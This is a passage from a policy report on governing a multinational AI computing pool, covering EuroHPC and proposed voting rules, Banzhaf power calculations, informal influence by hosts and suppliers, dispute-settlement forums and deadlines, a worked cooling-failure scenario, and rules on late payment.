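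The United States might be able to win the two-thirds vote alone. If companies, which get no vote, bought the full 23 per cent of equity on offer, countries would hold the other 77 per cent. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would then have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, of the votes, just over two-thirds. If the project instead counted votes as a share of all the equity, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent from its partners. Forethought does not specify which method it intends.

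The founders' test would then be the only secure limit on American power, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves it out. If only countries' equity counted, the draft would let the United States choose the company that builds AGI, decide when to deploy it and amend the treaty without any ally's support. The omission is probably a drafting error, since the main text presents both tests as real constraints on the United States.

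### EuroHPC's divided half

All of EuroHPC's voting rules are in force. Its Governing Board first tries to reach consensus and votes only if that fails. Under the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation, the EU holds half of the votes, which the Commission casts as one block. No decision can pass without them. How the states share the other half depends on the subject of the decision.

| Subject | How the states' half is counted | What a decision needs besides the EU's vote |
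|---|---|---|
| New members, administrative budget, director, access conditions for the EU's time | Equally among all participating states | At least 50% of the states' votes |
| Planning purchases, choosing hosts, choosing gigafactory consortia | EU member states only | At least 55% of those states, with at least 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, and its transfer, sale or scrapping | In proportion to what each state contributes to that machine | Enough states' votes to reach 75% of all votes |
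| Research, training and network projects | Equally at first, then EU member states only | 55% of the states' votes, then the 55% and 65% test |

All 27 EU countries belong to EuroHPC, so a decision under the population test needs the support of 15 of them. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population and could block a decision with the help of one more country the size of Belgium. Norway has no vote on which state hosts a new machine, even if it helps pay for the machine. When votes depend on equal shares or on money, the rules count absent members in the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

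The 75 per cent rule gives a large payer a veto. Let s be the fraction of the states' contributions to a machine that comes from one state. That state holds 50s per cent of all the votes, and the EU and the other states hold the rest. They can pass a decision without it only if

100 − 50s ≥ 75, which means s ≤ 0.5

A state that pays more than half of the states' combined contribution can therefore block a decision alone. On a high-end machine where the EU pays half, its payment could be little more than a quarter of the total cost.

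If votes at LUMI-AI follow the payments to the LUMI AI Factory, Finland holds 82 per cent of the states' half, or 41 per cent of all votes. The EU and Finland together have 91 per cent and can pass anything. Without Finland, the EU and the other five countries reach only 59 per cent. Those five, Norway, Czechia, Denmark, Poland and Estonia, are paying €56 million between them, but no combination of their votes would change a result. They still get their computing time and have a say while the board is looking for consensus, but they could not win a vote on selling the machine.

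### Who controls a gigafactory

The public governance body that approves sensitive access deals with foreign entities gives the gigafactories an extra layer of control. Under the Council of the European Union's 2026 amendment, the private consortium that manages a site must also get this body's approval before significantly changing the site's strategic purpose. It needs the same approval for substantial changes to its legal or financial structure that affect the EU's or the states' interests, such as a new ultimate owner, moving critical assets out of the EU, or a major financial restructuring.

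The public funders can therefore refuse some changes, but these powers do not let them direct the consortium. The list does not cover prices, the choice of chips or when they are replaced, though a hosting agreement could. The amendment also leaves the body's composition and working methods to that agreement, so how the body votes could differ from site to site.

When EuroHPC's Governing Board makes decisions about one of these bodies, the states vote in proportion to what they have committed to the site, and the 75 per cent threshold applies again. If only one state funds a site, that state holds all of the states' votes, and both it and the Commission have a veto. The Commission has half of the votes even though the EU pays at most 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. If the EU and the state each pay 17 per cent, the consortium pays the other 66 per cent but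 has no seat on the public body.

### Counting when a vote matters

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. Between 1958 and 1973, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a qualified majority needed 12. Since every other country had an even number of votes, their votes in favour could never total 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of a qualified majority vote.

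The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, measures how often a member's vote matters. The first step is to list every combination of members that could pass a decision. A member is decisive in a combination if the decision would fail without it. If d is the number of times a member is decisive, then

index = d ÷ (the sum of d over all members)

In the five-member pool, suppose each member's votes equal its share of the cost: 50 for A, 25 for B, 15 for C, 7 for D and 3 for E. A decision needs at least 75 votes. B, C, D and E have only 50 between them, so all nine winning combinations include A.

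| Combination | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 75 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 90 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 82 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 78 | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | 97 | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 93 | A, B |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 75 | A, C, D, E |
| All five | 100 | A |

A is decisive nine times, B seven times, and C, D and E once each, for a total of 19. A's index is 9 ÷ 19, or 47 per cent. B's is 37 per cent, and the others have 5 per cent each.

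The next table gives the index for several rules, in per cent. It also gives how many of the 32 possible combinations of yes votes, including the one in which nobody votes yes, can pass a decision.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Votes equal payments, simple majority | 79 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
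| Votes equal payments, at least 75% | 47 | 37 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Majority of the money and three of the five members | 48 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| A's votes capped at 30 and not reassigned, simple majority | 36 | 28 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| A capped at 40, the excess shared equally, two-thirds of votes or any four members | 39 | 30 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 11 |

If votes are weighted by contribution and a simple majority decides, A needs only one partner, and any of the other four will do. B therefore has no more formal power than E, although B pays €250 million a year and E pays €30 million. A can pick whichever partner asks for least, so B has good reason to want a higher threshold.

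Small differences in wording matter too. If the threshold were "more than 75 per cent" instead of "at least 75 per cent", the coalition of A and B would no longer win, and neither would the coalition of A, C, D and E. A's index would fall to 41 per cent and B's would rise to the same level.

The double majority in the fourth row is best for D and E among the rules that take account of money. A keeps its veto, because the others together have exactly half the votes and need more than half, but it has to persuade two other members, instead of one, to pass a proposal. Capping A's votes at 30 removes the veto, because B and C can then outvote A with help from D or E.

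The index can also reveal mistakes. Suppose the members cap payments at 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, and make votes proportional to payments. The votes become 30, 30, 24, 11.2 and 4.8. Any two of A, B and C now have a majority, and none of the three can reach one with only D and E. The two smallest members pay more and hold more votes than before, but their power has fallen from 5 per cent each to zero.

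The index, however, treats every combination of votes as equally likely, while real governments have allies. If E relied on A for its electricity and always voted with it, the two would hold 53 votes and decide everything under a simple majority. The index also measures only each member's share of power, not the total. Under a unanimity rule, each member would have 20 per cent, the same as with equal votes, but only one combination out of 32 could pass anything. It also leaves out who drafts the proposals, how much each member cares about the result, and deals that link one vote to another. These limits make it better for testing a draft statute than for predicting who will get their way.

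### What the IMF's record suggests

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, is the best-studied body that weights votes by money. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. The biggest decisions, including changes to the quotas that determine members' payments and votes, need 85 per cent of the vote, so the United States can block them alone.

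That veto delayed an IMF reform by five years. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved doubling the quotas and moving more than 6 per cent of quota shares towards emerging economies, but the reform could not take effect until the US Congress approved it in December 2015. It took effect the next month.

The economist Dennis Leech calculated in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002) that the United States had considerably more power over ordinary IMF decisions than its share of about 17 per cent of the votes suggested. But the IMF's executive board normally decides by consensus, so a calculation about votes can't show who prevailed.

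*The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), by Strom Thacker, found that countries that moved closer to the American position in UN votes were more likely to get an IMF loan. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, found that countries were more likely to take part in IMF programmes while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The second finding is stronger evidence that politics affects lending, because countries often get these seats by regional rotation and not because of their finances.

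Neither study shows that voting weight produces the influence. The American government has many other ways to make its views known to the IMF, which has its headquarters in Washington. Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the formal rules give smaller states more say than their power would justify, and that in return these states let the leading state override the rules when its most important interests are at stake. If he is right, capping A's votes would reduce its power less than the index indicates.

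### Influence without votes

The host has the most obvious informal influence. If B hosts the five-member pool, it has a quarter of the votes but controls the building, the power supply and most of the staff. It can delay a job it dislikes by announcing maintenance, and the other members would need many months to move the 60,000 chips elsewhere. A pool's operator has similar influence. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, Comsat, a private company set up by the American government, managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years and awarded the contracts to develop its technology.

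Suppliers can have even more influence, and their governments don't need to be members. In June 2026, for example, an American order ended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the models' release, and gave no details of the security concern behind it. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

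Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal instrument as a letter to one company, requiring a licence before any foreign person could get access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. While they were in force, the EU had to ask Washington rather than the company for access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), which lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off.

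Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the United States acted on domestic cybersecurity worries and hardly considered its allies. A pool could therefore lose a supplier without doing anything to provoke the loss.

The order concerned models that run on computers the company controls. Chips in a pool's own building would probably keep working under a similar order, but it could still stop new deliveries, spare parts and software updates. A pool with machines in the United States would be more exposed. Forethought would put half of its project's computing there, and an order against foreign nationals could lock the other members' staff out of that half.

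A large contributor can also gain influence by attaching conditions to extra money. The common reserve in the five-member pool is 10 per cent of the machine and costs about €100 million a year. If A offered another €100 million a year for extra computing time on projects that it approved, it would control as much discretionary time as the whole reserve provides, without winning a vote. The board could turn the offer down, but boards rarely refuse free computing capacity.

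Lending staff is a cheaper way for a country to gain influence. EuroHPC may use seconded national experts, under rules set by its board. If one country had lent it nine experts in 2023, when it had 36 staff of its own, they would have made up a fifth of the office. Seconded experts may write the technical specifications for a tender or the list of options that the board votes on. A new pool will need such experts because few people know how to run supercomputers, but it could limit how many come from one member and keep them out of decisions about their own country.

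Finally, a member can threaten to leave. If A left the five-member pool, the others would have to pay twice as much to keep the same machine. If E left, the others would pay only 3 per cent more. This would be true under any voting rule, so A would have a lot of influence even with one vote in five. The threat is more credible when a member has an alternative to the pool, and rich members usually do.

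Outsiders can exploit this too. Leicht expects that the United States would try to break up a middle-power coalition by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He suggests that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, though he accepts this would be politically difficult. How firmly these commitments bind members depends on the pool's exit terms.

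### Limits that large members might accept

The main objection to limiting the power of large members is that they won't join without control. Some evidence supports this. The United States started in Intelsat with a guaranteed majority, and the EU holds half the votes in EuroHPC. Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52 per cent because Forethought thinks the project would otherwise be infeasible.

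But the same cases show that large payers accept less than full control. From the start, the United States needed some allied votes for Intelsat's most important decisions, and it gave up its majority nine years later. The EU can block any decision in EuroHPC but can't pass one without the participating states. Germany has stayed in CERN for decades with one vote. Large payers apparently care most about preventing others from spending their money against their will, and a veto on certain subjects is enough for that.

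Requiring a majority of the money plus three of the five members would give A roughly this. The pool could then protect the smaller members by requiring two-thirds of the money and four of the five members for a short list of reserved matters. The obvious candidates are the allocation formula, permitted uses, new members, the choice of host and changes to the statutes. A would still have a veto on these matters, and so would any two of the other members together.

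Every extra veto makes a costly deadlock more likely. If the pool's €2.4 billion of chips lose 30 per cent of their value in the first year, they lose about €2 million a day, and a 60-day dispute that kept them idle would waste nearly €120 million. The founders could borrow Intelsat's idea of a voting threshold that falls after 60 days. They could also keep last year's budget and formula in force until the members agree on new ones, so that a veto couldn't shut down the pool. That default favours members who like the current rules, which gives small members another reason to negotiate hard at the beginning.

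A ceiling on votes is more ambitious. With a cap of 30, A would pay 50 per cent of the cost but hold 37.5 per cent of the remaining votes. It would lose its veto, so B, C and D could vote to increase the budget and leave A to pay half of the increase. A might accept the cap if the budget were a reserved matter, or if its payments were capped as well. Intelsat adopted its ceiling only when its agreements were renegotiated, so a new pool could also use its founding treaty to set a later date for lowering A's votes, by which time A's money would be easier to replace.

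An independent director limits the influence that large contributors can gain through daily management. EuroHPC's safeguards for the director's independence are fairly weak. The Commission draws up the list of candidates, and the board appoints one for four years and can renew the appointment once, but only if the Commission proposes it. A director who wants a second term therefore has good reason to keep the Commission happy. A single term of six or seven years, with an outside panel drawing up the list, would remove that incentive.

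Petropoulos and colleagues would let the director of their European laboratory choose and dismiss the other senior managers. A board of national political representatives would decide only on strategy, with votes partly weighted by investment, a weighted supermajority for major decisions and perhaps a tie-breaking seat for the Commission. They want politicians on the board because they think a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. Two expert boards outside the director's control would give advice, and one would publish parts of its internal audits. This would help small members most, since they don't have the resources to place their own people inside the organisation.

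Rotating the chair is easy to agree on but does less than other rules to limit large contributors. EuroHPC's board elects a chair for two years, renewable once, and the Commission's representative is always vice-chair. The chair matters mainly when it comes with control of the agenda or the right to rule on procedure, as it did at Intelsat. A chair could get around a list of reserved matters by ruling that the choice of host is routine, so members need a way to overrule the chair in a vote where each member has one vote.

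Splitting the machine among several hosts reduces the power of each. If the 60,000 chips stood at three sites of 20,000, losing one would leave the pool with two-thirds of its capacity, and any site could still run the 10,000-chip training job from the earlier example. But the pool would pay for three buildings and three teams, and a project that needed 40,000 closely connected chips could not run. Three sites also offer no protection against a chip supplier if all of them use its chips.

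Forethought adds two technical safeguards to its divided sites. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that nobody could use the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed. The encryption would work like a supermajority vote that no host could ignore. The kill switches are riskier, because if any founder could use one alone, it could stop everyone's work to get its way. A pool that adopted kill switches should require at least two or three members to act together to use them.

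## How disputes are settled

A pool will have disputes among its members and with its applicants, hosts and staff. Each kind of dispute needs a different forum. For example, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, cannot hear a start-up's complaint, and a staff tribunal cannot decide who pays to repair a burst cooling pipe.

| Who is in dispute | Example | Forum at EuroHPC | Forum in treaty organisations |
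|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant and pool | A start-up thinks the reviewers misread its plan | European Ombudsman, EU courts | Usually only an internal review |
| Two members | C and D disagree about the value of old chip hours | Whatever the states have agreed; EU courts on questions of EU law | The council, then the ICJ at CERN or arbitration at ECMWF |
| Member and pool | D wants more credit for the electricity it supplies | Governing Board, then EU courts | The council, then arbitration at ECMWF |
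| Pool and host or contractor | The host misses its uptime target | EU courts for hosting agreements | Usually arbitration |
| Staff and employer | The pool dismisses an engineer | EU courts | A staff tribunal or appeals board |

### Applicants who are turned down

EuroHPC awards research grants as well as computing time, and it took about seven months to decide one appeal over a grant. In April 2022 eleven organisations asked it to fund CompBioMed3, a project to adapt medical simulation software to the largest supercomputers. Reviewers gave the proposal 8 points out of 15, two below the minimum, and EuroHPC rejected it that August. The group asked for a review in September and added to its complaint in December, after obtaining internal documents. EuroHPC refused the request in April 2023.

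Three of the eleven then sued. The General Court (2026), the EU court that hears such cases first, dismissed their claim on 4 February 2026, almost three and a half years after the rejection. Over that time, a chip that loses 30 per cent of its value each year would fall to 29 per cent of its original value.

Without the project's coordinator, three of a consortium's eleven members sued EuroHPC over a rejection. EuroHPC argued that they had no right to do so and that such cases would disrupt its work. The court disagreed because the consortium was not a legal person, so EuroHPC's decision was addressed to every member, and because a successful claim would have benefited all eleven. A pool that funds large joint projects should therefore expect that any one partner may challenge a rejection.

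The three applicants lost because the court does not re-score proposals and checks only whether the reviewers' assessment was implausible. The earlier review, which took seven months, was even narrower. EU law limits it to procedure, so it could not consider the group's main complaints. According to the EU's online manual, applicants could also raise factual errors and obvious mistakes of judgement, but the court held that a manual could not widen the review beyond what the law allows.

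That review procedure covers grants, but EuroHPC's regulation gives applicants for computing time no equivalent right. It leaves the Governing Board to define a fair and transparent peer review. The quickest remedy may be to apply again. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) advises applicants who fail the administrative check to resubmit at another deadline, and that scheme had one about every two months. Regular Access has only two deadlines a year, so applicants there must wait five to seven months to try again.

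Applicants can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The 2021 regulation by the Council of the European Union expressly allows complaints about EuroHPC's decisions. The Ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot impose one. The Ombudsman does scrutinise redress procedures, and in June 2026 listed a case about how the agency that runs the European Innovation Council's funding had handled a request from a rejected applicant. Only EU citizens and people or organisations based in the EU can complain, so a Turkish university may apply for EuroHPC's computing time but cannot take a rejection to the Ombudsman.

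Other funders have faster procedures, all of them for grants. Eureka's *Eurostars redress procedure guidelines* (2026), for a scheme supporting innovative small firms, give applicants 12 days to object. An earlier edition promised an answer within 30 days of the filing deadline and let the redress committee recommend a new evaluation. If the 30-day limit still applies, the whole process takes about six weeks. ECMWF (2025) offers unsuccessful grant applicants a debriefing by a senior staff member, then gives them ten working days to request a review. Deadlines can also be too short. EIT Food's *Appeal Procedure/Redress Mechanism* (2026), from an EU-backed food innovation network, extended its filing period from 5 to 15 calendar days without giving a reason.

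A pool would have good reason to exclude scientific judgement from appeals, because reviewers disagree so often about mid-ranked proposals that many rejected applicants would ask for another review. But it should allow appeals over factual errors, such as a reviewer misreading how much memory a job needs. For example, applicants might have two weeks to object and the pool 30 days to answer, with someone outside the pool's management deciding. Successful appellants could receive compute hours from the common reserve, so that nobody else would lose an award that had already started.

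### Hosts and contractors

Every EuroHPC hosting agreement must contain an "arbitration clause" that sends disputes to the Court of Justice of the European Union rather than to arbitrators. EU law applies first, and the host country's law covers matters that EU law does not. The Council of the European Union's 2026 amendment requires the same clause for gigafactories. Both rules are in force.

The clause covers only EuroHPC and the host, the two parties to the agreement. The regulation does not provide a forum for disputes between host states over how they divide their own access time. If Denmark thought that Finland had taken some of its hours on LUMI, the remedy would depend on the partners' own contract. EuroHPC is not liable for damage that a host causes while operating a machine, so a user who lost hours through the host's mistake would have to seek redress from the host.

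When a gigafactory is spread across several countries, each host is liable to the EU only for the EU money it received, and the consortium's own agreement has to divide the remaining liability.

EU states also have less freedom than others to choose a forum, because the EU treaties forbid them to take disputes over EU law anywhere except the EU's own courts. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken this rule by taking Britain to an international tribunal over the Sellafield nuclear site. A pool that included France, Germany and Brazil could send most disputes to its own tribunal, but it would need an exception for disputes between France and Germany over EU law.

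An EU member state can challenge a EuroHPC decision in the EU courts without proving any special interest, but non-EU members such as Norway and Turkey would have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually, as a company would. A worldwide pool could hardly ask its members to accept one bloc's courts on those terms.

### Disputes between states

States have instead accepted the dispute clauses in the CERN and ECMWF conventions and in the agreement behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. All three clauses are in force.

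| Treaty | Who can use the clause | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Convention, Article XI | Member states | The Council helps the parties negotiate | The ICJ, unless the states choose another method |
| ECMWF Convention, Article 17 | Member states and the centre itself | The council helps the parties negotiate | A binding decision by an arbitration tribunal |
| ITER Agreement, Article 25 | The parties and the ITER Organization | Consultation, then mediation | Another procedure, only if the parties agree on one |

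CERN's clause has a gap, because only states can appear before the ICJ. If Germany claimed that CERN had overcharged it, the court could not hear the case. ECMWF's clause covers this situation and suits a compute pool better, since many disputes would be between one member and the pool's management. Under it, each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chair.

ITER's clause has the tightest timetable but the weakest outcome, a mediator's recommendation that the parties can ignore. Either side can ask the chair of ITER's council to mediate, and a representative from a neutral member steps in if the chair's own government is involved. The mediation meeting has to start within 30 days and finish within another 60. ITER's members include the United States, China and Russia, which probably would not have accepted a compulsory court.

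The ICJ has never had a case under the CERN Convention, and there is no public record of an ECMWF arbitration or an ITER mediation under their dispute clauses. ITER's members have dealt with years of delay and large cost increases by negotiating new schedules and budgets in the council. It is hard to know whether the clauses go unused because members settle their differences or because a formal case against a partner would be too damaging.

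The other forums get more use. CERN and ITER send staff disputes to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal in Geneva, which has decided many complaints from CERN employees. ECMWF has its own appeals board. Disputes with host countries sometimes go to arbitration. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory took Germany, its host, to arbitration over tax exemptions, and the tribunal ruled in 1990.

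Proposals for AI bodies have borrowed from the same tradition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict dangerous AI development, follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council can call on states to start settling a dispute and recommend a time limit. Under the draft, an executive council could also restrict a violator's AI work or make it give up hardware. The draft's commentary acknowledges that AI moves so fast that violations would be hard to establish in a reasonable time. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a more modest plan for a shared AI facility, proposes mediation under Finnish law, with arbitration or the courts as a fallback, and a steering group that can only make recommendations.

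### Immunity and the need for another remedy

Members grant a treaty organisation immunity, which stops any one country's courts, especially the host's, from controlling it. But immunity also blocks claims by people such as dismissed engineers and unpaid suppliers, who have no seat on the council.

In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that German courts could refuse to hear a claim against the European Space Agency because of the agency's immunity. Two men who had worked at its operations centre in Darmstadt for firms that supplied it with staff claimed that German law made them the agency's employees. The court ruled as it did largely because the men had reasonable alternatives, including the agency's own appeals board. Belgian courts later denied immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a dismissal case because they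 thought its internal appeals body was not independent enough.

The obligation is not absolute. In 2013 the human rights court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of the victims of the Srebrenica massacre, although they had nowhere else to sue it. That case concerned the use of force under the Security Council's authority, and a pool that rents out computers could hardly count on the same treatment.

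The court's rulings bind European states but not India or Brazil. In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court decided that international organisations generally have the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover commercial activity. A pool that sold spare computing time from a site in Texas might therefore have to defend itself in American courts, unless its founding treaty gave it stronger immunity.

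EuroHPC has narrower immunity than ECMWF. Nobody can seize its property without permission from the Court of Justice, but national courts can hear claims against it unless the EU treaties give the matter to the EU courts. A new pool could offer something similar by protecting its machines from seizure and agreeing to arbitration in all its contracts. Suppliers would probably ask for arbitration clauses anyway.

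### Decisions that arrive too late

A dispute over computing time can take longer than an award lasts. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), an award lasts six months. The CompBioMed3 group waited longer than that just for an answer to its request for review.

Arbitration between states, even friendly ones, is slower still. In July 2003 Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to arbitrate over the terms and costs of reopening the Iron Rhine, an old railway line. The tribunal ruled in May 2005, 22 months later. Chips that lose 30 per cent of their value each year would have lost almost half of it in that time.

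Sending a dispute to a technical expert does not guarantee a faster decision. Under the Indus Waters Treaty, a neutral expert decides certain engineering questions, and the decision binds India and Pakistan. The World Bank appointed the first such expert in May 2005 to examine India's Baglihar dam, and he gave his decision in February 2007. States will apparently accept an expert's binding decision, but a compute pool would have to set a deadline for it.

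The construction industry has the best models for settling disputes, because a builder may go bankrupt while waiting years for a disputed payment. The table compares four sets of existing rules.

| Rules | Who decides | Deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication of British construction contracts, under a 1996 law | One adjudicator | 28 days after the referral | Binding until a court, an arbitrator or the parties replace it |
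| FIDIC's 2017 model contracts for large engineering projects | A board of one or three people | 84 days | Binding until a settlement or an arbitrator changes it |
| Emergency arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), 2021 rules | One emergency arbitrator | Normally 15 days after receiving the file | Temporary order |
| UN expedited arbitration rules (2021) | Normally one arbitrator | Six months after the tribunal forms | Final |

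The British adjudication rule is the closest fit for a compute pool. Either side can start the process at any time and must send its case to the adjudicator within seven days. Both sides follow the adjudicator's decision, even if it is wrong, while they argue further, and the loser can recover the money later if the decision is overturned. ICC emergency arbitration looks even faster, but the 2021 rules exclude it when the arbitration agreement arises from a treaty, so a pool founded by treaty would have to write its own emergency procedure.

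Experts should decide only questions of fact, such as how many chips have failed, when the host learned of the failures and how long the repair should take. Governments are more likely to accept an expert's binding answer to these questions than to questions about what the treaty means. The members could choose a few experts in advance, from countries outside the pool if necessary, because finding someone acceptable to both sides can take weeks.

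A deadline for settling a dispute works only if missing it has a consequence. The most useful consequence is a provisional allocation, which divides the available compute hours by a fixed rule until the dispute is settled. Without one, the member that physically controls the machine keeps whatever it has taken and benefits from every delay.

The loser could then compensate the winner in later computing time instead of money. Governments may need parliamentary approval to pay damages, and foreign courts will rarely seize a state's assets to enforce an award, whereas a pool can move hours from one member's account to another's. It should add hours to make up for the chips' ageing, for example at the earlier lending rate of 1.43 hours for each hour repaid after a year. If the pool has replaced the machine by then, it would use its conversion rate between old and new chips to set the amount.

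EuroHPC's users get less than this. Under its 2024 AI call, a team that could not use its award because of a technical fault had to report the problem before the award ended. It could ask for an extension, but its total hours stayed the same. That works after a short fault on a machine with spare capacity, but after a long one, the extended projects would compete with the next round's winners for the same chips.

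Compute hours granted later also can't fully replace lost ones. A start-up that misses its product launch, or a health ministry that needed results during an epidemic, gains little from extra hours a year later. In such cases, the pool could let the winner of the dispute choose between hours and a refund at cost.

### When 30 per cent of the machine fails

Suppose B hosts the illustrative 60,000-chip pool, which uses ECMWF's formula and a 10 per cent reserve. A cooling failure shuts down 18,000 chips for 120 days. B keeps its own national users at full capacity and makes everyone else absorb the loss. The table shows the result in millions of GPU-hours over that period.

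| Account | Normal entitlement | If everyone loses 30% | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.3 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| B (host) | 32.5 | 22.8 | 32.5 |
| C | 23.4 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| D | 16.2 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| E | 12.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Common reserve | 15.6 | 10.9 | 9.7 |

Every account except B's loses 38 per cent instead of 30. B gains about 81,000 GPU-hours a day, or 9.8 million over the whole repair, worth about €21 million. That would be more than enough for the 10,000-chip training run used as an example throughout this report.

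Suppose first that the pool's statutes contain only a clause like ECMWF's. A complains, the council spends a few weeks trying to get an agreement, and A then asks for arbitration. The engineers would probably finish the repair before the first hearing. If the case took as long as the Iron Rhine arbitration, the tribunal would rule about a year and a half after the machine returned to normal.

With the faster procedures, the dispute could go through four steps. All the deadlines here are illustrative.

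The statutes give B 24 hours to tell every member how many chips have failed and how it is dividing the rest. Without this notice, A might not learn of the unequal cuts until the next monthly report. A objects on day 3.

An expert from the agreed list has 28 days to make a technical finding, so it arrives by day 31. She compares the job records with the electricity readings, confirms that 18,000 chips are down and finds that B's national jobs never slowed. By then B has used 2.5 million extra GPU-hours. The expert does not decide whether B was entitled to them.

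**Council decision.** The council has two weeks, until day 45, to order equal cuts. B should not vote on its own case. If it could, and a decision needed at least 75 per cent of the votes weighted by payment, B could block the order by winning over any one of the other four members, even E, because together they hold exactly 75 per cent. With B excluded, A would hold two-thirds of the remaining votes, so the rule should also require the support of three members.

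**Arbitration.** B can still ask a single arbitrator for a final ruling within six months. It might have a reasonable argument if the statutes promise each member a fixed number of hours, because they don't specify who bears a shortfall. B might add that it runs its hospitals' software on the machine. A would reply that the other members have the same promise, and that hosting gives B control of the machine but no priority in using it. If B obeys the council on day 45, it has gained 3.7 million GPU-hours, and the arbitrator decides whether it must return them. If B ignores the council until the repair is complete and is ordered a year later to repay 1.43 hours for each hour gained, it would have to give up about 14 million GPU-hours, or 14 per cent of its yearly entitlement.

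A one-sentence rule in the statutes could have prevented most of this. When capacity fell, every account, including the host's and the common reserve, would lose the same percentage from the moment of failure until the council or a tribunal decided otherwise. If B thought its hospitals deserved an exception, B would have to bring the case, and it would have less to gain from delay.

EuroHPC's rules partly settle who loses computing time when a machine breaks down. The EU's access time must match its share of the cost, so a host probably could not protect its own hours at the EU's expense. But the regulation does not mention breakdowns, and countries that host a machine together have to agree among themselves how to share the lost time.

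The members can also build the rule into the scheduling software. If they define entitlements as percentages of the hours the pool actually delivers, the software can apply the same shares to the 42,000 working chips without a further decision. This does not work if B has its own racks or if the statutes promise fixed numbers of hours. Other members' engineers should be able to see the scheduler's settings, since B's staff could otherwise change them unnoticed.

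Equal cuts need some flexibility, because a large training run can't simply give up 30 per cent of its chips. The pool should reduce each member's hours over a month or a quarter and let the member choose which jobs to stop. The founders can also list emergency services that keep running, as long as their hours come out of the account of the member that uses them. Equal cuts also give B a reason to repair the machine quickly, because it loses about 81,000 GPU-hours for each extra day of repair. Under its own arrangement, B loses nothing if the repair is slow.

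## Arrears, suspension, withdrawal and closure

Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, by which time the laboratory had better machines. A compute pool has less time to settle disputes, because its chips could lose half their value during a two-year argument over what a departing member should get back. The chips are also all in one country, so a member that leaves can't collect its share unless the host cooperates, and it may need an American licence to take the chips home. If the host leaves, it keeps the whole machine by default. Founders therefore need to agree the exit terms before they buy anything.

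### When a member pays late

ECMWF's rules on late payment are in force and fairly lenient. Members pay half their contribution before 20 January and half before 1 June, or all of it before 20 March. ECMWF can charge interest on late payments at the rate its British bank would charge it for a loan. Interest starts on the day after the deadline or on the 61st day after the member received its bill, whichever is later. If a member received its bill on 20 December, interest would start on 19 February, and the member could then ask the finance committee to cancel it.

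The centre can borrow to cover unpaid contributions, and every three months it sends all members a statement of who has paid. Its financial regulations do not take away votes or computing time from members in arrears.

In the illustrative five-member pool, interest alone would be a weak penalty for A. If A withheld its €500 million for six months at an annual rate of 5 per cent, it would owe €12.5 million in interest, while the pool would be short of half its budget.

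EuroHPC's rules, also in force, are stricter. Under the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation, the executive director writes to a member that has not paid and sets a reasonable deadline. If the member still does not pay, the Governing Board decides whether to end the country's membership or take other measures. The country loses its votes until it pays, and the other members do not have to cover the unpaid amount. The rule on non-payment does not mention computing time, so the board would have to treat a cut in hours as one of its "other measures".

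The Commission may also respond to missing or late national money by cutting the EU's own contribution or starting to wind up EuroHPC, so one country's arrears could cost the others more than the unpaid sum. The rule on votes covers any member, including the EU, and the board can decide nothing without the EU's vote. Taken literally, the rule would leave the board unable to make decisions if the EU fell into arrears.

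The United Nations waits much longer, and a country loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes at least as much as the contributions due from it for the past two years. Under that rule, A could use a third of the machine for two years, owe the pool almost €1 billion and still vote.

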